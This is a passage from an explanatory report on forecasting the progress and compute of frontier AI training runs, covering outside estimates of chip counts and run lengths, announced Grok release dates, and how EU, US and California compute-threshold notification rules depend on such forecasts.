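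For pauses, the length of the run matters as well, since a longer run has more time in which something can go wrong. If pauses occur independently at an average rate of $r$ per day, the chance of at least one in $d$ days is

$$1 - e^{-rd}.$$

OpenAI's two pauses both began between July and September. At a rate of two pauses every three months, a 60-day run has a 73% chance of a pause. At two pauses a year, the chance is 28%. The right figure depends on whether those three months were exceptional, and two pauses are too few to tell. The pauses also may not be independent. One incident can lead a company to look harder for others, or to fix the weakness that would have caused the next.

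The next step is to write out separate scenarios. Consider the 4,000-chip run again, on day 30 of training a 120-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, with 90% uptime. The probabilities here are invented:

| Scenario | Probability | Days left | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as planned | 65% | 46 | $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Pauses for two weeks, then continues as planned | 15% | 60 | $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
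| Stops 10% short of the planned tokens | 10% | 39 | $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Goes 20% beyond the planned tokens | 10% | 61 | $1.12 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

The average time left is 49 days, but the run doesn't finish then in any of the four scenarios. It is more useful for someone booking machines to know that there is a 25% chance of needing them for about two weeks longer than planned. The average compute, $9.45 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, is almost the same as the plan and doesn't show the 10% chance that the run will pass $10^{25}$ FLOP.

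These four scenarios leave out combinations, such as a pause followed by an extension. A forecaster can add rows for any that seem likely, or simulate the decisions along with the hardware faults. The probabilities need updating as the run goes on. If the chance of a pause is 15% with 46 days remaining and the rate is constant, it falls to about 3.5% when ten days remain.

Each scenario should state its conditions. For the top row, a usable forecast would be "46 days left if the target stays at 13 trillion tokens, the run keeps its 4,000 chips, uptime stays at 90%, and nobody pauses training." If the developer does pause the run, the forecaster can still estimate how many days of training will remain after it restarts, even if the restart date is unknown. If the developer has published requirements for restarting, the forecaster can separately estimate when the company will meet them. For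 Anthropic's next model, the forecaster would make one forecast for when pretraining starts and another for how long it lasts.

Forecasters can also use conditions to excuse their errors, by claiming that every late run broke one. The remedy is to publish the probability of each scenario beforehand and score those probabilities too. If a forecaster gives "continues as planned" a probability of 65% for each of 20 runs, about 13 should continue as planned. If only eight do, the forecaster has underestimated how often people intervene, even if the dates for those eight were accurate to the day.

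## Estimating a run's progress from outside the company

An outside analyst has no training log, so almost every number in the forecast is an estimate. Satellite images and power permits indicate how many chips a site holds, and company statements give a rough start date. The analyst can then assume a utilisation rate and use the hardware formula to estimate the compute used so far. Forecasting when the run will finish also requires its planned length, which companies rarely publish.

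### From a building to a number of chips

Sometimes the company announces the chip count. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, had 100,000 H100s when it came online around the start of September 2024. For most other sites, analysts estimate the chip count from the site's power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

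Cooling equipment is a useful clue because it stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch's model estimates capacity from the number and size of the fans. According to TechSpot, Epoch's researchers caution that this capacity can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

The next step is to divide the site's IT power by the power per chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* allows 700 watts for an H100 and multiplies by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, for a total of 1.27 kW per chip. A site with 127 MW of IT power could therefore run about 100,000 H100s. Permits may instead list the power of the whole facility, which Epoch AI puts at 20% to 50% above IT power. Mistaking facility power for IT power inflates the chip count by the same percentage. Using metered electricity use instead of capacity makes the count too low, because sites typically draw only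 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

Many sites also hold a mixture of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 MW of IT power and four types of Google's own chips, with a combined peak speed equal to that of 199,000 H100s. It lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative", so an analyst can know a site's size fairly well without knowing who trains models there.

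### How much of the site the run uses, and since when

Even an accurate count of a company's chips includes those used for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used about half of its compute for research and training. In 2024, the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. If that share also held in 2025, final runs used an average of 85,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total. Final runs don't last all year, so the share is higher while a large run is under way, but these figures don't show how much higher.

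One site may also host several runs. alby13 (2026), a personal blog, reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it, was training seven models at once at its second Colossus site in April 2026. SpaceX also sells computing capacity to other companies. Conversely, one run may use several clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples, and an estimate based on one building would be too low for them.

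The start date is rarely public. A run that uses a whole site can't start before the site opens, and it must have started by the time someone states that the model "is in training". These two dates can be months apart, which makes estimates especially uncertain early in a run. If a run began either 30 or 60 days ago, the estimate of its compute so far is uncertain by a factor of two. After 200 days, the same 30-day uncertainty affects the estimate much less.

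### Epoch's estimates of training compute

Epoch AI uses three methods to estimate training compute for its database of models. It prefers to count operations from the parameters and training data, because estimating from the hardware usually requires a guess at utilisation. It bases that guess on similar runs, and utilisation is typically between 30% and 50% for large ones. If it knows little about either the model or the hardware, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. This third method can't be used during a run, because an unreleased model has no public scores.

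The database gives each estimate a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | The developer reports the figures, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | a factor of 10 either way | Another detail is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 either way | Training time and hardware are themselves guesses |

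GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate depends on second-hand reports. A single label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and is set by the least certain of the three, so the compute estimate can be more certain than the label implies.

Post-training compute is easy to miscount because the database records fine-tuning in a separate column. Its main compute figure includes pretraining and any earlier model that the developer built on.

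### How long frontier runs last

Forecasters usually estimate a run's length from past runs. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020 that were each among the five largest by compute when published. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. A forecaster needs to know how far a single run may be from this trend, but the interval only covers the average trend.

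A run can't usefully keep getting longer, according to Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline $T$, and buys its chips on the start date $S$. If the effective compute that a dollar buys per unit of time grows at a rate $g$, the run achieves

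$$F(S) \propto e^{gS}(T-S).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$T - S = \frac{1}{g}.$$

Growth rates from different sources add. Epoch's newer estimates are 1.35 times a year for hardware and 3 times a year for algorithms, so $g = \ln 1.35 + \ln 3 \approx 1.40$ and the limit on a run's length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. At that rate, starting a week later gives about 2.7% more effective compute per dollar but shortens the run by a week. That week is only 1.9% of a year-long run, so the developer should have started later. It is 7.7% of a three-month run, so waiting would lose more compute than it gained.

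Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit on run length. It expects frontier runs to reach that limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms will improve. The limit is 12 months if they improve twofold each year, and under 6 months if they improve sixfold.

One objection is that a developer can add better chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to the article in which the developer spends its growing budget on new chips throughout the run but keeps its original algorithms. The limit is then 10.2 months. This assumes the article's original rate of algorithmic progress, which is only about 1.7 times a year. With the newer hardware and algorithm rates and the same budget growth, the equation gives about 6.6 months, so the update doesn't really make longer runs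 more likely.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 test of the theory on 95 past runs, found little sign that developers plan their runs according to it. The average run used a chip design 2.5 years out of date, so it is unlikely that developers were timing their starts to get the best hardware. The theory also attributes the chips' full cost to one model, although the chips keep their value after a run. The longest run in the data lasted six months, well below the limit in most versions of the theory.

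In a reply on the same page, Epoch accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantages of releasing late, but it still expects runs to last no longer than about a year. It seems reasonable to use the theory to give very long runs a low probability, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular run will take two months or six.

According to the reply, recent large runs, such as Llama 3's, often took up to 90 days. If run length grew 1.4 times a year from 90 days in mid-2024, it would reach almost six months by mid-2026. But alby13 reports that Musk said pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model, the largest of the seven at Colossus 2, would take about two months, so a forecaster has to allow for both durations.

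### An estimate with ranges

Take an invented site with about 127 MW of IT power. Satellite images show it still unfinished on 1 August, and on 1 October the company mentions that a large model is in training there. On 1 December it confirms that pretraining is still going on. The analyst's ranges, each meant to be right nine times in ten, are:

| Unknown | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
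| Chips | 70,000 to 140,000 H100s | 2.0 |
| Share of chips used by the run | 50% to 100% | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 1.7 |
| Uptime | 80% to 95% | 1.2 |
| Days since the start | 61 to 122 | 2.0 |

Multiplying all the low values gives $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP so far, and multiplying all the high ones gives $6.9 \times 10^{26}$, almost 16 times as much. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the 90% range narrows to between $9 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{26}$. Utilisation adds less uncertainty than the chip count, the share or the start date, and uptime adds hardly any. Inside the company, where the chip count and start date are known, uptime was one of the main problems.

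For the finish date, suppose that comparable runs last a median of 120 days and that 90% of them last between 60 and 240. The low end matches Musk's two months, and the high end is just under Epoch's limit. The top row of this table gives the resulting estimate if every start date in the range is equally likely, after removing the combinations in which the run would already have ended. The other rows show how better information would change the estimate.

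| What the analyst knows | Median finish | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| The ranges above | 19 January | 6 December to 18 May |
| The exact start date, 1 September | 17 January | 5 December to 14 May |
| The planned length, to within 20% of 120 days | 2 January | 5 December to 5 February |

The range in the top row is more than five months wide. Learning the exact start date would narrow it by only about three days, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the run's length. The run could still be anywhere from 36% to 95% done on 1 December. A credible statement that the run will take "about four months" would improve the estimate far more than another satellite image would.

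The analyst could instead estimate the run's length from a compute target. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. At the middle of the ranges above, the site performs $2 \times 10^{24}$ useful operations a day and would need about 250 days to match that. The target is still a guess, and the uncertainty in speed alone widens the estimate to between 140 and 430 days.

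Total pretraining compute is roughly $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ to $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If post-training adds between 4% and 100%, the whole model takes between $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ and $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. These ranges are much narrower than Epoch's "Speculative" label implies because the example assumes that the analyst has identified the right site and chip type, and that the run uses no other cluster.

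### What announced dates are worth

Musk announces dates for his company's models more often than most AI executives do, so the Grok models allow at least a small test of such forecasts. In mid-September 2026 he expected Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, to finish its initial training that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. On 10 November he wrote that pretraining "is done", in a post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. He didn't say when it had finished, so the forecast may have been exactly right or up to about seven weeks too early. In the same post he attributed some extra time to a rewrite of the software used for reinforcement learning and for running the model, which would explain a late release even if pretraining wasn't delayed.

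The two-month figure for the 10-trillion-parameter model is even harder to check. If the whole two months lay ahead in mid-April, pretraining would have ended in mid-June. The blog identifies this model as Grok 5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk still said in November that Grok 5 could beat a rival "within" two or three months. None of these accounts gives the date its pretraining ended.

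It isn't clear that "Grok 5" has always meant the same run. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, it was a 6-trillion-parameter model already in training in November 2025. LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying in January that training was under way. By April the size was 10 trillion parameters. An analyst who counted training time from November 2025 may have been timing a run that the company later dropped or replaced.

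Release dates are easier to check:

| Model | Announced release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Mid-June 2026 | Public release set for 9 July |
| Grok 4.6 | By 7 August | 12 August |
| Grok 4.7 | By 21 August, later early September | Week of 21 September |
| Grok 5 | End of 2025, later early 2026 | Still unreleased on 10 November 2026 |

The earlier date for Grok 5 comes from R&D World. The August dates for Grok 4.6 and 4.7 come from 0dev's *Elon Musk Announces Upcoming Release of 2T Parameter Grok 4.6 Model*, a weak source, but SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) confirms the release of 4.6. The later forecast for 4.7, three to four weeks from mid-August, comes from Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). All of these releases were late, by five days to most of a year. They all come from one company,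 so they don't show how late other companies' releases tend to be.

A late release also doesn't mean the training run was late. The company confirmed in late May that the base model for Grok 4.5 had finished training, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). A month later the model was in private testing and Musk wrote that reinforcement learning was still improving it, so "finished" must have referred to an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gives 9 July as the public release date, about six weeks after the announcement. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) listed Grok 4.8 as in testing with no release date on 29 November, when the gap was at least 19 days, or ten weeks if pretraining really ended in mid-September.

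Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. If a company promises a release on 1 March and the gap is three to ten weeks, pretraining would end between 21 December and 8 February, provided the company keeps its date. If safety tests delay the release by a month, that window doesn't change, but if pretraining is late, the window moves later too. An outsider can't tell from the new release date alone which of the two has happened.

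## Using the forecast to meet legal notification duties

European Union law requires some developers to report a training run on the basis of a forecast. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

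Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Because the deadline can start before the model meets the condition, the developer needs a compute forecast. A developer who waits until the logged compute passes $10^{25}$ may be months late.

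The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rule. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer who departs from them needs a good reason.

### From the estimate to the notice

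The European Commission's guidelines describe a procedure that starts before the first training step:

1. Before the large pretraining run begins, estimate the cumulative compute, including the stages that will follow pretraining.
2. If the estimate is above $10^{25}$ FLOP, notify the Commission within two weeks.
3. If it is below, keep track of the compute used so far and the total expected.
4. If the expected total later rises above the threshold, notify within two weeks of learning this.

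Developers make the estimate before a large run because they allocate computing resources in advance. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), they can therefore know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

The notice has to give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe the method, including any approximations. Developers submit it through EU SEND, the secure platform named in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

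The developer may estimate training compute by either standard method, from the architecture or from the hardware. The developer must judge the estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and document the assumptions and uncertainties. Operations count equally whatever their number format, so training at lower precision doesn't reduce the total.

Monitoring continues after release because the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run. A model released at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through further training. The Commission's reading is open to some doubt, because the recital that defines cumulative compute refers only to work done before deployment.

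### What belongs in the total

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives these examples, and warns that the list of exclusions may change:

| Use of compute | Counts towards $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including discarded data | Yes |
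| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the staff learn | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's output | No |
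| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Generating synthetic data can add more compute than one might expect. At two forward operations per parameter per token, generating a trillion tokens with a 120-billion-parameter model takes about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, it has to generate ten trillion to get a trillion useful ones, which takes $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is almost a quarter of the threshold, even though the useful tokens may be a small part of the training data.

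Compute used to generate synthetic training data doesn't have to count toward the legal total if the developer publishes the data, because the Commission says such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. As a result, two models with identical training can have different legal totals.

The guidelines don't separately mention the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. Those answers are private data that the model learns from, so the safest reading is that generating them counts, including any that the software discards. Generating answers used most of the GPUs in Khatri's experiments, so a forecast that covered only the parameter updates would leave out most of the machine time.

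Work that a developer rolls back is another unclear case. If a crash destroys 400 steps, the updates from those steps aren't in the finished model, so the steps probably don't count. The same reasoning would exclude the 28 billion tokens that BloombergGPT's developers trained on after the checkpoint they kept. A developer who counts from GPU-hours has to subtract rolled-back work, and should use measured utilisation and uptime. The hardware estimate for Beam that ignored downtime and slow running was off by more than the permitted 30%.

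A forecaster may need two compute totals for one model, because the guidelines count compute differently for different thresholds. They use a lower threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. For a model without systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), they count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Compute used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts towards the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold but not the $10^{23}$ one.

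### A run that crosses the line in post-training

Consider again the 120-billion-parameter model that trains on 13 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes $9.36 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold. Suppose that the developer also plans post-training of $1.0 \times 10^{24}$. The total is then

$$9.36 \times 10^{24} + 1.0 \times 10^{24} = 1.036 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The run reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP after $0.64 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of post-training, which is 64% of the way through that stage. At the pretraining speed and 90% uptime, pretraining ends on day 76 and the run reaches the threshold on day 81. Reinforcement learning usually uses the chips less efficiently, so the actual date would probably be later.

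The permitted error is much larger than the distance to the threshold:

| Estimate covers | Estimate | 30% lower | 30% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.22 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Pretraining and post-training | $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.35 \times 10^{25}$ |

Both ranges include $10^{25}$, so the developer can't be sure from the permitted accuracy alone whether the model's training compute will end above or below that threshold. The same applies to any estimate between $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.43 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

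Few models fall in that band. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus used an estimated $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and adding 30% gives only $8.8 \times 10^{24}$. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about $5 \times 10^{26}$, so the model would be above the threshold even if that figure were 31 times too high. Developers of the largest models can use a very rough forecast to tell whether they will cross the threshold, and precision matters mainly for models close to it.

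For those models, a small omission can change whether the estimate reaches the notification threshold. If the true compute were 7% above $6PD$, as with Apertus, pretraining alone would use almost exactly $10^{25}$ FLOP.

Rounding also hides the difference between the combined estimate and the threshold. To two significant figures, the estimate is $1.0 \times 10^{25}$, and so is every total from $9.95 \times 10^{24}$ to just under $1.05 \times 10^{25}$. The threshold applies to models that use *more* than $10^{25}$, so a developer near it should compare the unrounded total.

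The 30% margin also doesn't move the threshold in either direction, because under the guidelines a developer's duties depend on its best estimate. A developer whose best estimate is $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ doesn't have to notify just because the top of the range is above the threshold, but it does have to monitor the run closely. A developer whose best estimate is $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ can't use the margin to report $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ instead.

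### When the duty arises

The clock depends on what the developer knows, so the same finished model can have very different deadlines. Day 0 in this table is the start of pretraining:

| What the developer decides | Clock starts | Latest notice | Compute used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the post-training in the original plan | At the estimate, before day 0 | Two weeks later | Little or none |
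| Adds the post-training on day 30 | Day 30 | Day 44 | $5.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Extends pretraining by 20% on day 70 | Day 70 | Day 84 | $1.03 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

In the second case, the notice is due 37 days before the crossing, when the run has used a little over half of the threshold. In the third, the run crosses on day 81, three days before the deadline. The Act still requires notice "without delay", so a developer who knows on day 70 that the run will cross shouldn't wait until the last permitted day.

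A pause in training doesn't change any of these deadlines, because it doesn't change the total compute the run is expected to use. It does delay the date when the run crosses the threshold. A developer may have to notify on the basis of a forecast, but the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks begin when the model actually meets the condition. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the total compute for the notice and the crossing date for the other duties.

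The required likelihood of crossing is less clear. The Act refers to the moment when it becomes "known" that the model will meet the condition. The European Commission applies a lower standard, which is whether the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. Neither text gives a probability.

Suppose the developer is certain to do some post-training but hasn't decided how much. It gives a 40% chance to $0.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 40% to $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ and 20% to $2.0 \times 10^{24}$. The chance of crossing is then 60%, and it would be hard to argue that this isn't reasonably likely. A 10% chance that someone will extend pretraining probably isn't enough. For probabilities in between, the developer has to use judgement, and a dated record of its estimates would help show that it did so honestly.

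The Commission expects notice before release from developers who are training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold that they intend to release in the EU. A developer could argue that no duty exists until release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a model in training looks like one of those. The Commission's reading fits the rest of the Act better, since the words "will be met" would have little use if the duty always began at release. The Court of Justice could still decide otherwise.

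The intention to release matters under either reading, because the rule applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Releasing a model through an app or a cloud service counts as putting it on the market. So does using it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model kept solely for internal research may fall outside the rule, however much compute its training uses.

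The rule also depends on who does the training. Under the guidelines, a second company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If another company did the $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of post-training in the example, it would use less than 11% of the original compute. The combined total would still be $1.036 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but on these criteria neither company would have to notify because of compute. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

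If the original developer did the post-training itself, the model is already above the threshold. A second company would then become responsible for the result, and have to send its own notice, only if it used more than about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on the model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the guidelines use a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP as the cutoff instead.

### Arguing that the model isn't high-risk

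A developer can argue in its notice that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category despite its compute. A loss curve might help only in this part of the procedure. The European Commission asks what the developer knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including predicted benchmark results, and lists scaling analyses as one possible basis. A developer could support such a prediction with early losses and smaller models, though loss alone doesn't determine benchmark scores.

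The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The model in the example exceeds the threshold by under 4% and uses about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok 4. Its developer would have a plausible argument that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, if its expected benchmark results are also well below the best. Safeguards wouldn't strengthen that argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

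Sending the argument doesn't suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. A developer who expects to cross the threshold on day 81 gains from making the argument early, and should prepare to comply in case the Commission hasn't answered by then.

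### Enforcement since August 2026

The notification rule has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can also designate the model on its own initiative. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

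A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus changed other parts of the Act in July 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which concern uses of AI rather than training compute, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to the notification procedure and keeps the threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, so a developer planning a long run should check the figure again before relying on an old estimate.

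The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirms in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests were the first use of the powers, but doesn't name the companies that received them.

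According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes neither set as being about late notices or compute estimates, so the requests show that the regulator is active but not how strictly it will apply the forecasting rule.

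Checking a developer's estimate is harder. In an open letter to EU leaders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Public information can't fill that gap near the threshold. Even Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows an error of a factor of three either way, far more than the 30% that the Commission expects from developers. An outside estimate could expose a developer who reported $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a run of $10^{26}$, but the Commission would need the training log, the model's size and a list of the synthetic data to determine whether the run in the example ended at $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ or $1.04 \times 10^{25}$.

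### The American rules

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American companies to report every quarter on any training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. A run planned well in advance would therefore have first appeared in a report between three and six months before it began.

A company therefore needed to forecast whether the run would exceed $10^{26}$ operations and whether it would start within six months, but not when it would finish. A delay like the one Anthropic announced for its next model could have moved a run from one quarter's notice to the next without changing its compute.

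The proposal also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above $10^{20}$ operations per second and fast enough internal connections. That is about 101,000 H100 chips at the peak speed the EU guidelines use. Such a cluster could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation without interruptions. Reporting a cluster would have required a count of chips and a purchase date, but no forecast of a training run.

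The proposal was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule. It is still a useful design because it would have given the government advance notice of when a run was due to start, which the EU notice doesn't have to include.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" only once it has begun training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than that amount, so its status depends on a compute forecast from the first day of training.

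Frontier developers have to publish a report by the time they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use. These duties don't include notifying the state that training has started or finished.

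New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Like that law, the act mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but its deadline for reporting is shorter, at 72 hours. Unlike the EU's rules, it doesn't require a notice for each planned run.

Sorted by what the developer has to predict, the main duties are:

| Duty | Compute forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
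| EU notice before the crossing | Expected total | None, apart from the two-week deadline |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Running total | Day of the crossing |
| Commerce notice of a run (never in force) | Whether the run exceeds $10^{26}$ | Start of training |
| Commerce notice of a cluster (never in force) | None | Acquisition of the cluster |
| California: becoming a frontier developer | Intended total | Start of training |
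| California: report on a new model | None beyond that status | Release |
| California: incident report | None beyond that status | Discovery of the incident |

A developer who hasn't fixed the length of training may need a loss curve to forecast total compute, though none of these duties requires one. If post-training will continue until the model reaches a target pass rate, curves that fit the same early results can give very different compute totals. For a model near $10^{25}$ FLOP, those totals could easily fall on either side of the threshold. The developer can remove this uncertainty by capping all the compute that counts at $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A careful running total is enough to enforce that cap, regardless of the pass rate.

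## What authorities could plan from progress reports

The EU notice gives the Commission an expected compute total but no date, so officials can't tell from it when a model will be ready to test. A forecast of the run's progress would give them an estimated date, so they could find evaluators and arrange access to the model, plan tests for set points in training, and reserve time to review the results before release.

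This work has to start weeks ahead. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties for systemic-risk models. It treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The evaluators also need computing power, engineering help and, where possible, a version of the model with few safeguards. The developer also has to look for independent evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. If the 120-billion-parameter model from earlier finishes pretraining on day 76, outside evaluators can start that day only if the call opens by day 48. They would finish around day 104.

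Staff are scarce as well. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, the independent experts who led its drafting backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They expected the duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. If the office assigned six people to each model for 20 business days, and each person worked 220 days a year, evaluating 60 models in a year would take about 33 full-time staff. Evaluating 200 would take about 109, more than the entire proposed unit. Knowing the dates in advance wouldn't reduce that work, but officials could reschedule one of two evaluations that would otherwise overlap.

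### Trigger points in the EU code

Companies that sign the code agree to test their models throughout development, at trigger points they choose. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. It can also be a change in who uses the model, how much compute it runs on, or what tools it has. At each trigger, the company runs lighter tests, which can be automated, and widens the assessment if the results call for it. The company must do a full assessment before release.

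The code sets no figure for any trigger. One company could test every $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and another every two months, as long as each justifies its choice in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk.

The AI Office may receive that document too late to plan around it. A developer has up to four weeks after its notice to approve the framework, and another five business days to send it. In the last section's example, a developer who added post-training on day 30 could give notice as late as day 44. If it had no earlier framework, the trigger points could reach the office on day 79, three days after pretraining ended.

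The code doesn't guarantee officials time for review before release either. The developer's full report on the model is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. An authority that wanted four weeks to read the results before release would need a separate rule and a forecast of when the results would be ready.

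Companies that sign do have to forecast when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and has to include its assumptions and uncertainties. But it is about capabilities, possibly of a model that isn't yet in training, not the progress of a run.

None of this requires a loss curve. Using a loss-curve forecast to schedule official tests is a suggestion rather than current practice, though the code's list of triggers is open-ended enough to allow it.

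### Anthropic's compute trigger

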